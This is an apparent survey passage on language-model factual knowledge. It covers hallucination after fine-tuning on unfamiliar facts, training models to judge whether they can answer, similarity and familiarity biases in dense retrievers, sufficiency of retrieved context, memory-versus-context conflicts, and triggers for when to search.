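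When they instead recalculated each version's confidence from the consistency of its answers, the version with the right answer had higher confidence in 63% to 68% of these cases. These figures give equal weight to facts gained and facts lost. Confidence therefore follows changes in knowledge to some extent, but much less well than you would expect from the overall AUROC of about 0.9.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

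Further training can also make a model lose facts it knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on other questions reached 43.0% when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, then fell to 38.8% as it learned the rest. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell to 56% after long training on unknown facts alone, compared with 98% after training on well-known facts.

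Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented this fall. The model then answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. That is only about 36% of all questions, so it also declined some that it could have answered.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model has little stored information to connect a training question to its answer, it can reduce its error by learning what kind of answer such unfamiliar examples usually have. The model would later give that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions. In one test, the correct options for all the unfamiliar training questions were B or C, and Llama 2 7B then favored B and C whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

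Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with unfamiliar training questions labeled "I don't know." The model then gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of these labels to random questions instead, familiarity did not affect how often the model gave that reply. Fine-tuning can thus link a familiarity signal from pretraining to a refusal, but the link may not stay appropriate once the model learns or loses facts.

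Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later studied why old facts disappear. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, they found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the name in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored that attention.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models the countries of invented places, which had either realistic names such as "Bergadena" or random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen 39 percentage points below its peak in the models taught realistic names, but at most 4 points in those taught codes. The codes should have caused about as much harm if the main cause were a habit of answering without knowledge or a lack of storage space.

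Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with an associative memory much like a Hopfield network. If *k* is the vector for a place and *u* the output direction for a country, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes Milan's score for country *y* by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\bigl[u_y\cdot(u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u)\bigr]\,\bigl[k_{\text{Bergadena}}\cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\bigr]$$

where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The more the two places' vectors overlap, the more the new fact pushes Milan's answer towards Greece.

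Milan may remain a familiar name while this happens. Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure familiarity, but Gottesman and Geva found this pattern with their probe, whose scores for other entities stayed high after training had halved the accuracy of the answers. After further training, a familiarity signal can therefore stay low for facts the model has learned and high for facts it can no longer recall.

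Forgetting is partly avoidable. A training method that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version reduced forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

### Training the judgment along with the facts

Fu and colleagues developed a three-stage method to keep the judgment up to date:

1. **Teach the facts with small corrections.** The model writes its own responses, and training changes only the wrong answers within them. For example, if a response names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the correction replaces only her name with Jane Austen's. The researchers save several versions of the model along the way.
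2. **Train the judgment on every saved version.** The correct judgment for a question is "yes" for versions that answer it correctly and "no" for the others, so memorizing one judgment per question isn't enough.
3. **Train the judgment and response together.** The model reasons briefly, judges whether it can answer, then either answers or explains why it can't. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer after "yes" with 2 points and a valid explanation after a justified "no" with 0.5. A wrong answer costs up to 2 points, and declining a question the model could answer costs 1.

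The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 trivia questions that were not part of the training.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.69 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.52 |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.60 |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.77 |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.81 |

Stage 2 improved the model's judgment the most. The gain in accuracy over the original model is within the variation between runs. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning may be too favorable to the new method, since three more fine-tuning runs with different settings averaged an AUROC of 0.63. An existing method applied to the original model matched the final AUROC but lowered accuracy to 62%. The new method's main advantage is therefore that the model's judgment remains useful after it learns new facts. The final model still judged that it could answer 43%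 of the questions it got wrong, down from 68% for the original model.

The judgment also needs retraining after each update. Over three rounds of new facts, the AUROC of a judgment trained only in the first round fell from 0.80 to 0.75, and its illusion rate rose from 46% to 75%. With retraining in each round, the AUROC stayed at 0.80 and the illusion rate fell to 20%. The judgment may partly reflect which questions are hard. Fu and colleagues didn't rule this out, because they didn't compare it with a classifier that sees only the question's text.

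Park and colleagues instead trained the judgment by making many slightly altered copies of a model, scoring each on both its answers and its judgments, and moving the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. In five small open models, this raised *d′* from 0.04–0.64 to about 0.9 or 1.0.

They also tested whether the improvement carried over to newly learned facts. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, but *d′* stayed near 0.2. After judgment training on ordinary trivia, *d′* for the fictional questions rose to 0.65, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

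Park and colleagues argue that this rules out familiarity with the question, because the events were fictional. But fine-tuning would have made half of the questions familiar. If the test covered both halves, as accuracy near 50% suggests, the model could have done well by recognizing the questions it had trained on.

### High judgments for consistent wrong answers

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the model's trained judgment depends on anything besides correctness. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 were wrong. They sorted these questions by how often the most common wrong answer appeared.

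| Share of samples giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average *J* |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 840 | 0.41 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 178 | 0.49 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 71 | 0.57 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 29 | 0.59 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 31 | 0.81 |

The judgment rose from 0.41 to 0.81 even though the model got every question wrong. This resembles Koriat's accessibility account, in which the feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. The overall correlation is modest (ρ = 0.24), and the highest group contains only 31 questions. Fu and colleagues didn't run this test on an untrained judgment, so it's unclear whether their training created the pattern.

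Adding text before the question had an even larger effect. On a set of 1,460 questions, a few unrelated words lowered the average *J* from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. Related but false sentences raised *J* to 0.77, while accuracy fell from 41% to 40%. True related sentences raised *J* only to 0.68, but raised accuracy to 51%.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar pattern in ten models that they trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On topics left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. They then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers:

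$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the *M* options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy, measured by the probability of the right option, is only 0.01.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were far too high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across the ten models, the predictions began to track consistency early in training. They tracked accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to those in the training data.

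## Similarity scores and familiarity in retrieval systems

If a model can't recall an answer, *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) may let it read the answer. RAG searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The score that ranks the passages shares a weakness with name familiarity, because a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it.

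### How a retriever ranks passages

A *dense retriever* uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, called embeddings. BGE-M3, the retriever in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), represents every text with 1,024 numbers. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*:

$$s(q,d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

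If the retriever scales every vector to length 1, the score is the inner product *q*·*d*. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, so for each new question it only has to compute one vector and compare it with the stored ones.

Suppose someone asks which club Anna Berg, an invented footballer, played for in 2015. Passage A says that Anna Berg played for Malmö in 2012. Passage B is a long report on the 2015 French season that mentions Berg's goals for Lyon. The table gives each text a vector of four numbers.

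| | Anna Berg | Playing for a club | The year 2015 | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Passage A (Malmö, 2012) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Passage B (Lyon, 2015) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Passage A has a cosine of 20/21, or 0.95, with the question, while passage B has 13/(√21 × √18), or 0.67, so the retriever ranks the passage about the wrong year first. Even if passage A had the right year, its score would rise only to 0.98, because the year contributes so little to the question's vector. The individual numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear meanings, but the same error can occur when the name affects the question's vector much more than the year does.

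### What raises a similarity score

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers with pairs of passages made from Wikipedia articles. When the passages were otherwise similar, most retrievers scored the one containing the answer higher. But they also gave higher scores to passages that were shorter, repeated the subject's name, spelled it as the question did, or put the relevant fact first.

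The researchers then tested several of these preferences together. For a question about who published the game "Assassin's Creed Unity", one passage repeated the title and said that the game had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, but in the middle of eight unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, the best of eight retrievers ranked the passage with the answer higher 8% of the time, and the worst 0.4%. This shows that a repeated name can affect the ranking more than the presence of the answer. The figures don't estimate how often retrieval fails in practice, because ordinary documents are rarely this unhelpful.

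GPT-4o was right 93.6% of the time when given the passage containing the answer. When given the passage the retrievers preferred, it was only about as accurate as with no passage. When a false answer was added to the preferred passage, accuracy was as much as 34% lower than with no passage.

A retriever can also favor an answer that its own network finds familiar. Many retrievers start as language models, so they have learned facts as well as how to compare texts. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, measured this familiarity as

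$$x = \log p(o^{+}\mid u) - \log p(o^{-}\mid u)$$

where *u* is an unfinished statement, *o*<sup>+</sup> is the answer on record and *o*<sup>−</sup> is an alternative. For "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", these were India and Bulgaria.

In one test, both passages stated Roy's citizenship but named different countries. A harder test compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which is false but addresses the question, with "Mukul Roy died in India", which doesn't address it. The table gives the share of 1,000 examples in which retrievers ranked the passage with the familiar answer higher. Without any bias, the share would be 50% in the first test and 0% in the second.

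| Retriever | Both passages address the question | Only the other passage does |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

In the half of the examples where Qwen3-Embedding-8B favored the recorded answer most strongly, the figure rose from 65% to 75%. But some of the supposedly irrelevant passages came close to answering the question. For questions about something's country, for example, the irrelevant passage might give the location of its headquarters, and this retriever chose the irrelevant passage 98% of the time. It never did so for questions about diplomatic relations. Avigad and colleagues also selected only examples in which the retriever's network already favored the recorded answer.

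Favoring a familiar answer can help when that answer is right, but that is also when retrieval is least needed. It is more of a problem when a fact has changed or a question has several correct answers. On a set of questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers tended to rank passages supporting a familiar answer above passages supporting equally correct but less familiar ones.

### Retrieval scores and correct answers

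*Query performance prediction* is the task of estimating how well a search has worked without knowing which documents are relevant. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested whether such estimates predict the quality of a model's answer. Llama 3 8B answered 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, each with the two best passages from Wikipedia. The researchers measured answer quality by F1, the overlap in words with the reference answer, and correlated it with each predictor using Spearman's ρ.

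They used three retrieval systems: BM25, which matches keywords; MonoT5, which reorders BM25's results; and E5, a dense retriever.

| Predictor of answer quality (ρ) | BM25 | MonoT5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the best passage | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Five retrieval-based predictors combined | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| All predictors combined | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

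The best passage's score therefore only weakly predicts whether the answer will be good, since a correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. The full combination also used the passages' readability, general quality and predictability to the model. Tian and colleagues didn't include a predictor based only on the question's text, so some of the correlation may reflect easy questions that also have close matches.

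They also tried to predict *utility*, the difference that the passages make:

$$U = \mathrm{F1}(\text{with passages}) - \mathrm{F1}(\text{without passages})$$

Predicting utility was harder. The full combination reached only about 0.25 for each retrieval system, because utility also depends on what the model has already learned. For example, one relevant passage about basketball's most valuable player award said that the winner had received it a record six times, but left out his name. Llama correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" without a passage, but got the question wrong when given this one.

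Sampling several answers may not reveal a retrieval error, because each sample usually draws on the same passages. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a system that was asked which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion in Egypt honors. The answer is Seti I, but the system retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and answered "Ramesses II" all five times. In Julka's tests, all five answers agreed in 59% of the errors made with dense retrieval and 42% of those made with a knowledge graph, a store of linked facts. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, is zero in all these cases.

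Some of these errors don't come from retrieval, since a model can also be consistently wrong from memory. Julka therefore tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree, the passages support it and the retrieval looks sound. Of the accepted answers, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But the rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, and its precision fell to 81.6% outside the data used to set it up.

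### Nearest-neighbor language models

In some models, similarity directly determines how much a stored example affects the output. The *nearest-neighbor language model*, or kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, runs a language model over a collection of text and stores the hidden state at each position along with the token that came next. When it later generates text, it finds the *k* stored states closest to the current one. In the description in *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022), each neighbor votes for its own next token, with a weight that falls exponentially with distance:

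$$p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} e^{-d_i}, \qquad p(w) = \lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(w) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is usually the squared distance to neighbor *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is that neighbor's next token, and λ sets how much weight the neighbors get as a group.

Suppose the three nearest examples for Obama's birthplace have distances of 1, 2 and 3. The closest continues with "Chicago" and the other two with "Honolulu". The neighbors then give Chicago 67% and Honolulu 33%. If the language model alone gives Honolulu 60% and Chicago 30%, and the neighbors' weight λ is 0.25, the combined probabilities are 53% for Honolulu and 39% for Chicago.

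Only the differences between distances affect the votes in kNN-LM, so distances of 101, 102 and 103 produce the same votes as 1, 2 and 3. If λ, the share of the prediction that comes from retrieval, is fixed, three remote examples therefore get as much weight as three close ones. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) instead makes λ depend on how similar the retrieved examples are to the query. This improved perplexity by 4% over the original kNN-LM on a set of Wikipedia articles.

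But better perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that the neighbors improve the prediction of a token only if they give it a higher probability than the language model does. Even close neighbors may not do this. In the Obama example, a close match that raised λ to 0.6 would make the model answer "Chicago", by 52% to 44%.

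### Relevant but insufficient passages

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a passage's relevance from whether it contains enough information to answer the question. It calls a context, meaning all the retrieved text, *sufficient* if it supports a plausible answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error means and what causes it is highly relevant, but insufficient unless it also names CERN.

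The definition allows inference, but only from what the text says. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Because the answer doesn't have to be true, it's possible to judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but a sufficient passage can still give a false one.

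People labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts without seeing the reference answers. Joren and colleagues then had language models label the same pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for checking whether the context contained the reference answer.

The table shows how five models from 2024 answered these 115 questions. The contexts were sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

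| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Correct, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

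Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels to study three larger question sets, FreshQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. FreshQA covers recent facts, while many questions in the other two require combining several facts. The context was sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA and about 45% in each of the other two.

The models declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved text. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% wrongly when the context was insufficient. These two error rates aren't fully comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which the search failed, which may be harder.

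Passages don't always increase errors. Without passages, Mistral 7B declined only 8% of HotpotQA questions and answered 60% incorrectly. Its error rate fell to 44% with passages, counting good and bad ones together. The risk seems greatest for a model that would otherwise decline, because a relevant passage can lead it to answer even when the passage lacks the necessary fact. This resembles the Karpathy error, in which a familiar name apparently suppressed Claude's default refusal.

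GPT-4o correctly answered about 60% of the questions with insufficient context on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, so declining all such questions would be too strict. Some needed only a yes or no, and for others the model could fill a gap from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict errors. At the strictest settings on HotpotQA, Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was more than 10 percentage points higher with this method than with confidence alone, but the method made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue.

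They also trained Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know" where the context was insufficient. On MuSiQue, the trained model declined only 2% of questions and got 75% wrong, up from 59% before training.

### Answers from the passage or from the weights

A model may not use a passage in its prompt. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to detect whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's weights. To create examples with a known source, they tested whether a model could produce a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the answer had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in.

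The probe used a weighted average of all layers' hidden states at the first token of the answer. On new examples from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68.

Brink and colleagues tested whether familiarity explained this result, since in the training data the model knew all the answers that came from the weights and none that came from the passage. They used questions that a model could answer from either source. The probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage, whereas a detector of stored facts would have attributed them to the weights. When the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to the weights, so it wasn't simply detecting that a passage was present. It did less well, scoring 0.72, when an irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words.

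Models were more likely to make errors when they used the wrong source. The risk of error was up to about 70% higher when a model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of the knowledge in its weights, and about 30% higher when it relied on its weights but the answer required the passage. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the right source.

The choice of source matters most when the two sources disagree. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trained an earlier probe on such conflicts, using prompts that contradicted the answers the model produced without them. On this kind of conflict, that probe scored 0.64 to 0.76, while Brink and colleagues' probe, which was never trained on conflicts, scored 0.77 to 0.81.

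In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) studied whether language models answer from memory or from the prompt when the two conflict. They gave 31 models 47,299 prompts that first stated a false capital for a country and then asked for its capital. Seventeen of the models gave the memorized capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in written English. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such effect. The researchers suggest that models trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly, or that the measure of how common each name is may not match Qwen's training data.

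Other factors had larger effects than familiarity. How often Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer changed by 95 percentage points when the final sentence began with "Of course" instead of asking a question. Replacing the single false statement with a fluent passage supporting it made every model favor the false answer more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) explains the difference between two earlier results by the quality of the evidence. In one, models kept their memorized answer 47% of the time when researchers had swapped a name in the passage, while in the other, they followed a fluently written false passage 96% of the time.

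Whether a retrieved passage is more accurate than what a model learned in training depends on the case. Argentina was the men's football world champion from 2022 until Spain beat it in the 2026 final, so a model with older training data should follow a passage about that match. But a model should not follow a false passage when it has learned the correct answer. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that required knowledge from training fell from 89% to 34% when highly plausible passages contradicted that knowledge.

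### Familiarity as a trigger for retrieval

Searching takes time and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so some systems search only when the model seems likely to answer incorrectly without it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold based on page views. The system searched if the question's subject fell below the threshold; otherwise, the model answered from memory.

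The invented example of 200 subjects shows how much such a trigger can improve accuracy. Without retrieval, the model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions about known subjects and 5 of 100 about unknown ones. Suppose that with retrieval it gets 60% right in both groups, whether or not it already knew the answer.

| Policy | Searches | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 75 |
| Always search | 200 | 120 |
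| Search for unknown subjects | 100 | 130 |
| Search whenever the model would be wrong | 125 | 150 |

The familiarity trigger does better than constant searching with half as many searches. But it fixes none of the 30 errors about known subjects, 18 of which retrieval would have fixed. In Cheang and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B was wrong almost half the time even about the most popular subjects, partly because of associated hallucinations, and a trigger that skipped these subjects would catch none of those errors. For a model like GPT-5.4, which was less accurate about popular entities in *Beyond Questions*, a popularity trigger may even skip the entities the model is more likely to get wrong and search for the ones it is more likely to get right.

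Counting mentions in the training data could give a better threshold than page views, but the mentions must refer to the right entity. When *LMEnt* retrieved passages by identifying entities, at least 97% of them mentioned the right one. For two methods that matched the name as a string, the share fell to 84% and 27% as they retrieved more passages.

More recent triggers respond to the particular question or answer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and reason in several steps, describes four kinds:

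- **Token confidence.** The system searches when the model gives a low probability to a token it is writing.
- **Agreement.** Rowen searches when different models, or answers in different languages, disagree.
- **Hidden states.** CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR look for signs of uncertainty inside the model.
- **Explicit requests.** Self-RAG trains the model to write a special marker when it needs a document.

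Token probabilities and hidden states cost almost nothing extra to read, while checking agreement requires several complete answers.

To improve accuracy, a trigger has to predict whether a search will help, not just whether the model is unsure. Tian and colleagues found this utility hard to predict even with the retrieved passages available, and a trigger that acts before the search doesn't have those passages.

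Token probability also fails to flag errors that a model makes with high confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 500 wrong answers that Mistral 7B had given with a probability of at least 95%. Of these, 320 came from PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, and 180 from TriviaQA, which mostly covers common knowledge. A system that searches only when token probability is low would not have searched for any of them at any reasonable threshold. The first token of the right answer typically ranked sixth among all possible tokens for the TriviaQA errors and 42nd for the PopQA errors, so the model was often close to the right answer on familiar topics.

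Another approach is to search every time and check the results. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) describes *Corrective RAG*, which uses a separate network to score each retrieved passage from −1 to 1. On PopQA, the system kept the passages if at least one scored above 0.59, replaced them with web search results if all scored below −0.99, and otherwise used both. This can catch a failed search about a famous subject, for which a popularity trigger would not have searched at all, but it requires more searches.

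A search for a familiar subject can also return an unhelpful passage, given the biases Avigad and colleagues found. If a retriever's network associates Obama's birthplace with Chicago, it could rank a passage about him teaching law there above one that gives his birthplace as Honolulu.
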